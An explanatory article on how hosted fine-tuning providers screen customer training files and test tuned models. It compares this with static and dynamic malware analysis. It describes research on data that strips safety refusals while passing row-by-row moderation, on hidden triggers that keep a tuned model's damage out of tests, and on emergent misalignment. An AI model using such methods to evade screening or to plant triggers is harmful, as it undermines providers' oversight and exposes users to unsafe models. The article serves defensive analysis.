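# Screening Customer Fine-Tuning Data: Reading the Dataset Versus Testing the Tuned Model

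## Why can a customer's training file make a safe model unsafe?

In hosted fine-tuning, a provider trains a private version of its AI model on example data that a customer uploads, and the customer uses that version through the provider's servers. Businesses buy this service to give a general-purpose language model a particular tone, output format or skill. The original model has normally gone through safety training, so it refuses requests for help with fraud, malware and similar harms. Further training on a customer's file can undo those refusals, whether or not the customer intends it.

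Providers can read the submitted file before training, which is a data screen, or run the tuned model in a sandbox (an isolated environment) before the customer gets access, which is a behavioural test. Malware analysts call the equivalent methods static and dynamic analysis, and software package registries face the same choice. How well either method works depends on what a harmful file looks like and what it does to a model.

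### From a file to a tuned model

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, specifies a text file in which each line pairs a prompt with the answer the model should learn to give. A shop might pair "Where is my parcel?" with a reply in its preferred tone. The file needs at least ten of these rows. OpenAI reports improvements from training on 50 to 100 rows and suggests starting with 50 good ones. The customer uploads the file, picks a starting model and launches a job. Minutes or hours later, the service returns the name of a new model that accepts prompts like any other.

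What happens in between is an optimisation. Write θ for the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and let each row i consist of standing instructions sᵢ, a user message uᵢ and a target answer aᵢ. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, express training as the search for a change in the weights, Δθ, that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

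where p is the probability that the model produces the target answer. Each training step nudges the weights so that the target answers become more probable. Nothing in the expression mentions safety. The refusals are one more pattern in θ, and they survive only as far as the customer's rows happen to leave them alone.

Hosted services often avoid changing all the weights. Microsoft, for instance, uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and learns small corrections to them, each the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has 131,072 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the original, so training is faster and cheaper.

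On Microsoft's service, the customer can delete the tuned model but cannot download it, and nobody else may use it. Microsoft does not share the training data with other customers or with the companies whose models it hosts. When Microsoft tunes an OpenAI model, OpenAI does not see the file, so any screening of the data falls to Microsoft.

OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning for customers. Under its deprecation schedule, new customers lost access on 7 May 2026, and customers who had not recently used a tuned model lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

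### Openly harmful, harmless-looking and honest data

In an openly harmful file, each row pairs a dangerous request with a helpful answer. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that surprisingly few of these rows could make a safe model unsafe. They tested models on 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5, and counted the share that got the worst grade. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful rows, which cost under $0.20 on OpenAI's service, raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten rows and to 80.3% with fifty. The ten-row job on Llama-2 took five training steps, and none of the test instructions appeared in the training data.

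A few rows cannot have taught the models how to do everything on that list. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, concludes that the training removed guardrails and exposed behaviour that was already there.

Data that looks harmless but is written with bad intent is harder to screen. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten rows with no toxic or sensitive content, designed to target the model's general willingness to comply rather than any particular harm. Neither OpenAI's moderation classifier (a model that scores text for categories of harmful content) nor GPT-4 acting as judge flagged any of them. After training on these rows, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave worst-grade answers 87.3% of the time and Llama-2 did so 72.1% of the time. A reviewer who checks each row of such a file for harmful content will correctly find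 none.

A customer who means no harm can also make a model less safe by training it on a file with nothing wrong in it. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions with answers, and many developers have trained on them. One pass through Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Both increases are smaller than those a malicious file produces.

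Those models are old, and providers have had three years to improve their safety training. The most thorough recent measurements of honest data come from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, published in November. They took eight open chat models and trained each with LoRA on 1,600 rows from one of five ordinary datasets, three times over with different random seeds. The datasets were Alpaca, Dolly, Code-Alpaca (programming instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions). They then put 288 harmful requests to every tuned model and counted how often it complied. Three of the eight models show the range of outcomes:

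| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-13B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.7% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Alpaca | 34.4–59.0% | 19.4–29.2% | 13.2–21.9% |
| Dolly | 34.0–57.6% | 29.2–47.6% | 16.3–21.9% |
| Code-Alpaca | 35.8–42.7% | 6.9–11.8% | 13.9–16.7% |
| GSM8K | 0.3% | 24.3–35.8% | 0.3–1.0% |
| MedQA | 1.0–1.4% | 0.3% | 0.3–0.7% |

*Harmful compliance after ordinary fine-tuning, lowest to highest of three runs, from Cao and colleagues.*

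Broad instruction data weakened refusals, while narrow task data mostly did not. The exception was GSM8K, which left Llama-3.1-8B as safe as before but made OLMo-2-13B much less safe. Llama-3.1-8B trained on Dolly complied with 34.0%, 44.1% or 57.6% of harmful requests, depending only on the random seed. The training method also matters, since updating all of Llama-3.1-8B's weights on the three instruction datasets produced compliance rates of 53.5% to 84.4%. The harm therefore depends on the starting model and the training run as well as the file, and someone who has only the file lacks information about the other two.

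These percentages aren't directly comparable with the ones from 2023, because Cao and colleagues counted any substantive attempt to help, even a partial one, while Qi and colleagues counted only responses that received the worst grade. The newer study also tested no model above 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how much safety the largest commercial models would lose.

Qi and colleagues offered two guesses about why training on school mathematics or cooking tips might affect refusals: the model forgets its safety training, or training for helpfulness pulls against it. Cao and colleagues tested the forgetting idea. In each starting model, they fitted a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to 138 tuned models. At the end of the request, the probes still classified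 at least 97.7% of requests correctly in every tuned model. But at the last position before the answer begins, they missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models whose refusals had weakened.

The tuned model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests, at least in a form a probe can read. The change comes later in its processing, where it turns a request into the start of an answer. It is still unknown whether this change causes the weaker refusals or only accompanies them, and the probes did somewhat worse on requests from unfamiliar sources. But a shallow change of this kind would explain why refusals weaken so quickly. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance rose by a median of 9 points over the first 200 rows, out of an eventual 22.

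### Effects that go beyond weaker refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model behave badly even if it still refuses harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on data with a narrow flaw. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by tuning models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the tuned models praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. They gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the code alone cannot be responsible.

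Training on bad advice can do the same damage as training on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports this result for advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice. Training on about 200 benign samples could reverse the damage from insecure code. The kind of misbehaviour varies with the data, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026): insecure code tends to produce control-seeking and privacy violations, while incorrect advice produces directly harmful recommendations. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow data generalises so widely.

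The evidence is mixed on whether an honest customer's data can make a safe model unsafe. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment from natural, human-written data only when the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the starting model was already slightly misaligned. But in *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a model on wrong answers to mathematics problems, with no harmful content, and misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with mildly wrong training answers to over 60% with the most wrong ones. They found a related effect after training on a single false fact, and suggest that a true but recent fact could do the same if it contradicts what the model learned earlier. This suggestion is an extrapolation from experiments with false facts, but it is relevant to honest customers because updating a model's knowledge is a fairly common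 reason for fine-tuning.

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through training data unrelated to that trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for cats, and collect its answers to unrelated queries. They then train a "student" model on those answers and ask it about animals. In the best-known version, the student acquires the preference for cats even though the answers are only lists of numbers. Transfer is most reliable when both models come from the same starting model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which hidden trigger behaviour, a more serious concern for providers, also transferred this way.

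The effect may not be dependable. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it peaks at intermediate adapter ranks and disappears when training updates all the weights. It also depends on context. In one of their experiments, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the student received the same standing instructions as in training, but only to 12.9% when it received none. These findings only partly reassure a provider, because hosted services do use low-rank adapters, and a test under different instructions will miss an effect tied to the training instructions.

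A trigger is a feature of the input that switches on behaviour the tuned model otherwise does not show. It can be a word, but the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lists long text templates, themes and switches of language, and treats triggers more as conditional patterns than as particular strings. It distinguishes triggered behaviour from safety drift, which is weakened safety on ordinary inputs without a trigger. Qi and colleagues measured how well a trigger can hide damage. One tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo gave worst-grade answers to 4.2% of the plain test instructions, close to the 1.8% measured before tuning, but to 63.3% of the same instructions when they included the trigger.

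### How to score a check

Researchers report screening results using a few standard measures. In a made-up example, a provider receives 100 fine-tuning jobs, 10 harmful and 90 harmless, and a check sorts them into three levels of suspicion.

| Suspicion score | Harmful jobs | Harmless jobs |
|---|---|---|
| High | 7 | 9 |
| Medium | 2 | 18 |
| Low | 1 | 63 |
| Total | 10 | 90 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful jobs that the check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless jobs that it flags. If the provider flags only the high band, the detection rate is 7 out of 10, or 70%, and the false-alarm rate is 9 out of 90, or 10%. Flagging the medium band as well raises the detection rate to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 30%. Judging a check requires both rates, because a check that flags every job has a 100% detection rate but also a 100% false-alarm rate.

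AUROC summarizes how well a check ranks jobs without fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that the check scores a random harmful job above a random harmless one, with ties counting as half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table contains 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. Each harmful job in the high band scores above 81 harmless ones and ties with 9, which gives 85.5 points. Each one in the medium band gives 72, and the one in the low band gives 31.5. The total is 774 out of 900, an AUROC of 0.86. AUROC is useful for comparing checks, but it can make them look better than they are, because two checks with the same AUROC may differ widely at the low false-alarm rates a provider can tolerate. Precision, the share of flagged jobs that are harmful, also depends on how common harmful jobs are, and the table's rate of ten in a hundred is only illustrative.

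### Who controls what

The customer chooses every row of the file and, after getting access to the tuned model, every prompt sent to it. The provider chooses the starting model and the training procedure, runs the servers, and decides whether to give the customer access at all. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service, the only training setting they could change was the number of passes through the data. Li and colleagues call this black-box access, meaning that the attacker can upload data and observe outputs. Attackers who edit weights directly, or who publish doctored adapters for others to download, are a separate problem that a hosting provider's checks do little to address.

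Under this division, the provider can read the whole file, compare the tuned model's internals with the starting model's, and question the tuned model for as long as it is willing to pay for. But it does not know what the customer will ask afterwards. A submitter who planted a trigger knows which prompt to send, while the provider has to guess it among all possible inputs. The provider also does not know the customer's intentions. A harmful file disguised as support conversations looks much like a company's file of ordinary ones. Even an honest company's file may weaken the model's refusals, and a check that looked only for malice would let that model through.

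## What checks do providers run today?

Microsoft and OpenAI both screen the customer's file before training and test the tuned model before the customer can use it. The checks run automatically, and a job has to pass both. Each company describes the steps in its developer documentation. Customers have also posted job logs and rejection messages on public forums that show the order of the steps, how long they take and some of the ways they go wrong.

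### Microsoft's pipeline

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the data check for fine-tuning GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. While the service imports the training file, it scores the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity level, the job fails before training begins. The customer receives a message that lists the categories and asks for corrected data.

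Otherwise training goes ahead, and Microsoft holds back the finished model for a second check. The service simulates a conversation with the model and scores the replies in the same four categories, an approach Microsoft also uses to test its base models. If the model produces harmful content at more than an "acceptable rate", the customer can't deploy it. The customer gets a second message that names the categories and suggests reviewing the training data. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails either check, even when it has trained the model.

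Microsoft sets the thresholds for its fine-tuning checks, and customers can't change them. Some customers can adjust Microsoft's content filters for models in use, but those settings don't affect the fine-tuning checks. The evaluation runs in a private workspace in the customer's region, and Microsoft keeps only the verdict, deployable or not deployable. This protects confidential training data, but it presumably leaves little to examine when a customer disputes the result.

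When Microsoft announced the checks, it wrote that it wanted to prevent bad actors from adapting powerful models for malicious ends. Yet the four categories (violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm) leave out fraud and malware. That gap probably matters more for the data screen than for the test, because a file about fraud may contain nothing that falls in the four categories. Refusals tend to weaken together, as they did in Qi and colleagues' experiments with ten harmful rows, so a model that has started helping with fraud will often fail the test on violence too.

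The models in Microsoft's description are old, but customers still use them. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a February post on the company's Foundry blog, davevoutila (2026) wrote that current customers could keep training both models and that hundreds of customers were using tuned versions.

A newer guide to Foundry, Microsoft's AI platform, also describes safety evaluations. A customer can pause a job partway and use the model saved at that point, but Microsoft releases it only after the evaluations finish, so stopping early doesn't avoid them. The guide also offers automatic deployment, which puts a model into service as soon as training succeeds. For those jobs, the automated checks may be the only ones done before people start using the model.

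### OpenAI's pipeline

OpenAI screens a customer's data file when the customer starts a job, not when the customer uploads it. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, larger files take longer to screen, but a file that has passed can be reused in later jobs without another wait. OpenAI also screens the customer's separate test file. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer provides prompts and a grader that scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The rows need not contain target answers, so there may be less to screen than in an ordinary fine-tuning job.

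After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories. Several are subdivisions of hate, harassment, self-harm and sexual content. Others cover instructions for illicit acts, propaganda, sensitive data, and advice that violates OpenAI's policies, which are not on Microsoft's list. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many of the evaluated examples in a category fail. It then tells the customer which categories fell short, so the customer can retrain with those in mind.

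Separate thresholds for each category make OpenAI more likely to catch a harmful model, but also more likely to block a harmless one. Suppose each category's test wrongly fails 1% of harmless models and these errors are independent. A harmless model would then have a 0.99¹³, or about 88%, chance of passing all 13 tests, so OpenAI would block about 12% of harmless models. Real errors probably overlap, which would lower that percentage.

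As at Microsoft, a customer who pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job can use the resulting snapshot only after a safety screening. Both companies also let customers start a new job from a previously tuned model. In that case, the new training file contains only part of what the final model has learned, while a test of the final model covers every round of training.

Two customers' logs show these steps. OpenAI's service validates the files, trains the model, creates it, and only then evaluates it against the company's usage policies. The first customer posted a log for GPT-4.1 mini on OpenAI's developer forum in February 2026, under the title *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. The second reported the same problem in May, in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, after two runs on GPT-4.1 nano and one on GPT-4o mini.

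| Step | February job | May job |
|---|---|---|
| File validation | 7 seconds | Under 1 second |
| Training | 47 minutes | 45 minutes |
| First test attempt, until the retry | 11 minutes | Under 1 second |
| Second test attempt, until the retry | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |

*Times calculated from the two customers' logs. Neither log gives the length of the third attempt.*

The validation times are short for a safety screen. The logged step may check only the file's format, or the May customer, who had already run other jobs, may have reused a file that had passed before. The test times aren't typical, because every attempt ended in an internal error. Other customers in the February thread had the same failure with unrelated datasets, which suggests the fault was in the service and not in their models.

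When such a fault occurs, OpenAI withholds approval. After the third attempt in February, the job's status became "failed", although the test had produced no result for the model. This is the cautious choice, because releasing untested models during an outage would defeat the purpose of the test. However, a customer who doesn't read the log closely could mistake an outage for a rejection. The May customer asked whether the finished model was usable anyway, which OpenAI's account of failed safety checks doesn't cover.

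The name "refusals_v3" suggests that the test sends the model requests it should refuse and counts how often it does so. Error messages in another thread, *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, fit that reading because they report failures while the test was running for particular categories, including hate, illicit acts and sexual content. If this is right, the test targets the weakened refusals that ordinary fine-tuning can cause. It would be less likely to find a trigger, because a tuned model with a trigger can refuse requests that lack it almost as often as the starting model does.

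### Rejections that customers dispute

Many of the complaints on OpenAI's forum are about the data screen. Customers are most often puzzled that its results differ from those of OpenAI's public moderation tool, a classifier that developers can run on their own text. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer ran each row of a file through the tool, which flagged almost nothing, but OpenAI still rejected the file as unsafe. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer reported that every row had a very low score, below 0.001. OpenAI rejected that file for every GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o model the customer tried but accepted it for GPT-3.5.

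In a third case, from the thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, the tool flagged 17 of a customer's 900 rows. The customer removed them, but OpenAI still rejected the remaining file. Someone else in the thread, by contrast, had trained successfully on rows that the tool flagged.

These reports don't prove that the rejections were wrong. OpenAI's rejection message gives two possible grounds: the file contains "too many examples" that violate its policies, or it is meant to create a model whose outputs would violate them. The second ground concerns the purpose of the whole file, which no score for a single row can measure. Qi and colleagues' ten harmless-looking rows passed row-by-row moderation and still made a model unsafe. A fine-tuning screen that did no more than the public tool would miss such a file. The acceptance on GPT-3.5 suggests that OpenAI applied different standards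 to different starting models, or had strengthened the screen only for the newer ones.

Microsoft's customers have run into a similar mismatch. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) describes a file that Microsoft's screen rejected for violence after Cohen had cleaned it with OpenAI's moderation tool. The data included scenes from films and television. The cleaning script set a strict threshold of 0.001 but never used it, so it removed only the rows that the tool flagged at its ordinary setting. Even a correct script would have tested the data with OpenAI's classifier rather than Microsoft's.

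The complaints are more credible when they come from people building safety classifiers. A model has to be trained on threats to recognise them. A typical row pairs a threatening message with the label "threat", and the tuned model learns to produce the label, not the message. But a screen that scores all the text in a row together will detect the threat and may reject the file. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, reported that Microsoft rejected a dataset for "violence (70)", where 70 is apparently the number of offending rows. The classifier needed those rows, and the organisation already had approval to modify its content filters. Ayala asked whether that approval could extend to the fine-tuning checks, but nobody posted an answer.

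An academic who wanted to classify political speech had the same difficulty with OpenAI. In the thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, the researcher explained that the training data contained crude language and political argument. Support staff recommended removing the problematic rows, but that would have made the results impossible to compare with those from an earlier model. The researcher then tried a public benchmark of political statements from Twitter, and OpenAI rejected that too. Another customer in the thread couldn't train on moderation examples, and a third had trouble with election campaign emails.

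The screen may reject even data meant to make a model safer. One user in the *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* thread warned that OpenAI can reject a file that pairs harmful requests with refusals. If so, a customer whose model fails the refusal test can't easily fix it with the most obvious kind of training data.

Customers also complain that they can't tell what to change. OpenAI's message about an unsafe file doesn't include the row or category, and the customer who started *Fine tuning is almost impossible* objected to this. Several people resorted to submitting parts of their files to find out which would pass. In *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*, a customer whose therapy assistant failed the screen couldn't find a way to contest the decision.

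The vague error messages were at least partly deliberate. In the thread *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, someone who appears to be an OpenAI employee explained that the company had kept them vague to prevent abuse and was making them more specific. The same person acknowledged that the moderation system sometimes blocks images incorrectly. A detailed message would help an honest customer correct a file, but it would also help an adaptive submitter, someone who changes a submission to get past the checks.

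The same dataset can pass a provider's checks once and fail them later. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer retrained GPT-4.1 mini on a dataset that had previously produced an acceptable model, using the same seed and settings, and the new model failed. A reply in the thread reported that OpenAI had since released an update to prevent this. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a customer made a similar complaint about the data screen, saying that OpenAI was blocking nearly all jobs even though it had accepted the same data before.

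A wrong verdict matters more when the job is large. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?* (July 2026), thomas11 disputed a harassment finding against a $500 job. The data taught the model a specialised programming language and, according to the customer, contained no negative words. OpenAI's support chatbot replied that the failed job had cost nothing. The customer's next attempts were stuck at file validation for a week.

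### The missing error rates

These reports show that some customers find the checks unpredictable, but they don't show how often the checks reject harmless jobs. Customers whose jobs pass have little reason to post, and outsiders can't inspect the files to verify how those who do post describe their data.

Microsoft's documentation doesn't give the severity level that fails a file or the rate of harmful replies that fails a model. OpenAI's doesn't give its 13 pass thresholds or the number of examples behind each result. Neither includes a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for the company's checks. One security argument for keeping thresholds private is that a submitter who knows them can aim just below them. That argument is weaker for overall error rates, which would help customers judge how far to trust a verdict without showing anyone how to change it. Independent measurements of moderation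 classifiers can't substitute for the error rates of a complete pipeline.

### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI began phasing out fine-tuning in May, and its pipeline will stop taking new jobs on 6 January 2027. On 14 January, OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two of the three models it offers for supervised fine-tuning. Their tuned versions will stop working then too, so a customer who trains one on the last possible day will have it for about a week.

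OpenAI said it was shutting down self-serve fine-tuning because demand was falling. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email telling developers that newer models are "much better at following instructions and formats" and that prompting them is now cheaper and faster. The quoted passages don't mention safety. One customer, who posted other parts of the email in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, suspected that OpenAI wanted to save money.

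Hosted fine-tuning will continue elsewhere. When Sawers wrote in May, Google still offered it for Gemini through Vertex AI, and Amazon offered it for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. Customers can also download some models' weights and tune them on their own machines, where no provider can screen the data or test the result.

| | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Data screen | Four harm categories, during data import | Automated screen, at the start of the job |
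| Message about a rejected file | Names the harm categories | Cites usage policies but no category or row, according to customers |
| Test of the tuned model | Simulated conversation, scored in four categories | 13 categories; customers' logs include a refusal test |
| Message about a rejected model | Names the harm categories | Names the categories below threshold |
| Thresholds | Fixed; values not given | Fixed; values not given |
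| Detection and false-alarm rates | Not given | Not given |
| Snapshot from a paused job | Available after safety evaluations | Available after safety screening (reinforcement jobs) |
| Charge for a rejected job | None | None, according to one customer; time spent on safety tests is free in reinforcement jobs |
| Access to training | Extended in February 2026 for current GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini customers | Active existing customers only, until 6 January 2027 |

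## What did malware analysts learn about reading a file versus running it?

Microsoft and OpenAI publish no error rates for their fine-tuning checks. For four decades, malware researchers have compared reading a file with running it, and they have measured how often each method fails and why.

### One suspicious file

Static analysis examines a file without executing it. Its simplest tool is the signature, a pattern of bytes from known malware that a scanner looks for in other files. Signatures reliably identify malware that analysts have already studied, but they miss malware that shares no pattern with it. Antivirus companies therefore also train classifiers on features of the file, such as its headers, the system functions it calls and the readable text inside it.

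Dynamic analysis runs the file in a sandbox, usually a virtual machine, and records events such as new or deleted files, changes to system settings, network connections, and interference with other programs. An analyst or a classifier then evaluates the record. This takes much more machine time than reading the file, because each run occupies a machine for minutes.

Bad Rabbit, ransomware that spread through Ukraine and Russia in October 2017, went through both kinds of check. According to Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017), a user in St Petersburg downloaded it at 11:17 a.m. on 24 October, thinking it was a Flash update. Microsoft's antivirus software flagged the file as suspicious, locked it and uploaded a copy. Within seconds, a classifier on Microsoft's servers estimated an 81.6% probability that it was malware. Microsoft blocks a file only at 90% or more, to avoid stopping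 legitimate programs, so the software let the file run.

Meanwhile, a sandbox ran the copy and recorded the changes it made to the system. Another classifier, which used both this record and the file's features, raised the probability to 90.7%. Microsoft blocked the program when the next customer downloaded it at 11:31, but nine customers had already run it. After that, Microsoft could recognise the file by its hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, without analysing it again.

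The sandbox added nine percentage points to the score, which then cleared the threshold by less than one. As Microsoft points out, a customer who tolerated more false alarms could have set a lower threshold, and the first score would then have been enough to protect even the first victim. The sandbox was worth running in this case because Microsoft wanted few false alarms, and reading the file alone could not give enough certainty. But one example that a vendor chose for its own blog can't show how often this happens.

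### What reading misses

Some of the limits of reading are a matter of logic. Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can correctly tell every virus from every program that isn't one. A virus, in Cohen's sense, is a program that infects other programs by inserting a version of itself. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a perfect detector, D, exists. For any program, D finishes its work and correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus".
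2. Someone can then write a program, P, that contains D and applies it to P itself.
3. P does the opposite of what D predicts. If D answers "virus", P infects nothing. If D answers "not a virus", P infects other programs.
4. If D answered "virus", P would infect nothing, so it wouldn't be a virus. If D answered "not a virus", P would infect other programs, so it would be one.
5. D is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is perfect. No perfect detector can exist.

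Cohen argued that a detector can't escape this problem by watching what programs do. A compiler, a tool that turns source code into a working program, counts as a virus under Cohen's definition when it compiles a new version of itself, but it does so only when given particular inputs. To know whether the behaviour will occur, a monitor has to judge those inputs by their appearance, so it faces the original problem again. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur's review of such results lists detecting trigger-based behaviour among the problems that no program can solve in general.

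The proof shows that every detector fails on some program, but not how common those programs are. Cohen added that for any particular virus, some scheme can detect it, although no scheme can detect every virus. As Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". Cohen suggested accepting both false alarms and missed viruses, and reporting events that are rare in normal use once they pass a threshold. Cohen also warned that an attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it.

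Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) showed in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* that the difficulty is also practical. They rewrote three computer worms to make the code harder to analyse without changing what the programs did. An advanced detector, which looked for the meaning of instructions instead of fixed byte patterns, recognised all three originals but none of the rewritten versions. Of four commercial scanners, two missed all three rewritten worms and the other two missed one each. Three worms are a small sample, and the detectors are now almost twenty years old, but a program can still carry out the same actions through very different code. Moser and colleagues called dynamic analysis "a necessary complement", because most disguises stop working once the code executes.

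A scanner could treat packing as a warning sign, but it would also flag harmless programs. Packing compresses or encrypts a program, which unpacks itself when it runs. Malware authors use it to hide code, and software companies use it to protect intellectual property. In *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) studied three years of files from a security company and found packing in about 75% of the malicious ones and, in some periods, 50% of the harmless ones.

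Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier on packed malware and unpacked harmless programs, an imbalance that can easily arise in practice. On new harmless programs, its false-alarm rate was 2.6% for unpacked files and 23.4% for packed ones. In another experiment, every harmless training file came from one group of packing tools and every malicious file from another. The classifier learned to recognise the packing tool, so when the researchers swapped the groups for the test, its accuracy never exceeded 12.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

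Commercial products made the same mistake. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 ordinary Windows system files, packed them with a tool that legitimate companies use, and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that passes files to many antivirus engines. Six of these engines relied on machine learning and static features, and 553 of the files were flagged as malware by at least five of those six. Researchers often use VirusTotal's results to label their training data, so a harmless packed file can enter the next classifier's training set as malware.

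More balanced training data helped somewhat. A classifier trained on both harmless and malicious packed files had a false-alarm rate of about 12% and missed about 11% of malware. Many packing tools leave traces of the original program, which the classifier could use. But it did poorly on files from unfamiliar tools. When the researchers left one of three tools out of training, the false-alarm rate on files from that tool ranged from 44% to 83%. When they encrypted whole programs, the classifier could no longer distinguish harmless files from malicious ones.

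### What running misses

A sandbox records only what a program does during one run, under one set of conditions. Some malware checks for signs of analysis and, if it finds any, stops or behaves harmlessly. Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, built a tool that recognises and counteracts 53 known evasion techniques and used it on 183,340 Windows programs. More than 40% of the malware from 2020 used at least one of these techniques, compared with about 30% in 2016.

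Other estimates differ. *A Systematical and longitudinal study of evasive behaviors in windows malware* (Galloro, Polino and colleagues, 2022) examined 45,375 samples and found that the prevalence of evasive malware rose only slightly, by 12%, between 2010 and 2019. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a range of 40% to 80% of all malware. The estimates probably differ partly because researchers define evasion differently. Maffia and colleagues found that legitimate programs commonly use four of the supposed evasion techniques for ordinary purposes. A sandbox that treated those four as proof of malice would wrongly flag legitimate programs, the same mistake that classifiers made with packing.

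Checks for virtual machines became less common over the period that Maffia and colleagues studied. They suggest this is because many companies now run their real servers on virtual machines, so malware that avoided them would miss valuable targets. If they are right, the best protection for a sandbox is to resemble the places where the program will really run, which is hard to do completely. In *PFUZZER*, Bottura, D'Elia and Querzoni (2025) describe behaviour that depends on the machine as probably the longest-standing challenge for automatic analysis, and report that people still find most of it by hand.

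A short sandbox run usually misses little of what a longer run would show. In *Does Every Second Count?*, Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021) first tried to learn how long companies run a suspicious file. They submitted a harmless program that sent them a message every ten seconds, and 32 sandboxes executed it. Most ran it once, for between 30 seconds and 4 minutes. The researchers then ran 100,000 malware samples and recorded which blocks of code executed and when. The first two minutes accounted for 98% of the blocks executed during the whole observation. A classifier was also most accurate when it used the events from those two minutes.

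A newer study supports short runs, though it puts the best length slightly higher. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The rhythm of execution*, estimated the probability that running a sample longer in a sandbox would reveal anything new. The probability was 9.2% after three minutes and 7.4% after five. A press release about the study, HEP Journals' *Optimizing Sandbox Execution Time to Improve Cyber Threat Intelligence Collection* (2026), gives 5.6% after ten minutes and recommends runs of three to five minutes. The right length depends on what the analyst wants to know. Küchler and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with runs of up to an hour, in which the first five minutes revealed only 23.6% of the network destinations that the malware contacted.

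The 98% figure describes only the code that executed. Küchler and colleagues estimated that samples typically executed between 10% and 40% of their code in the sandbox. Some of the rest may never run anywhere, but some presumably needs a condition that the sandbox didn't provide and that a longer run wouldn't provide either.

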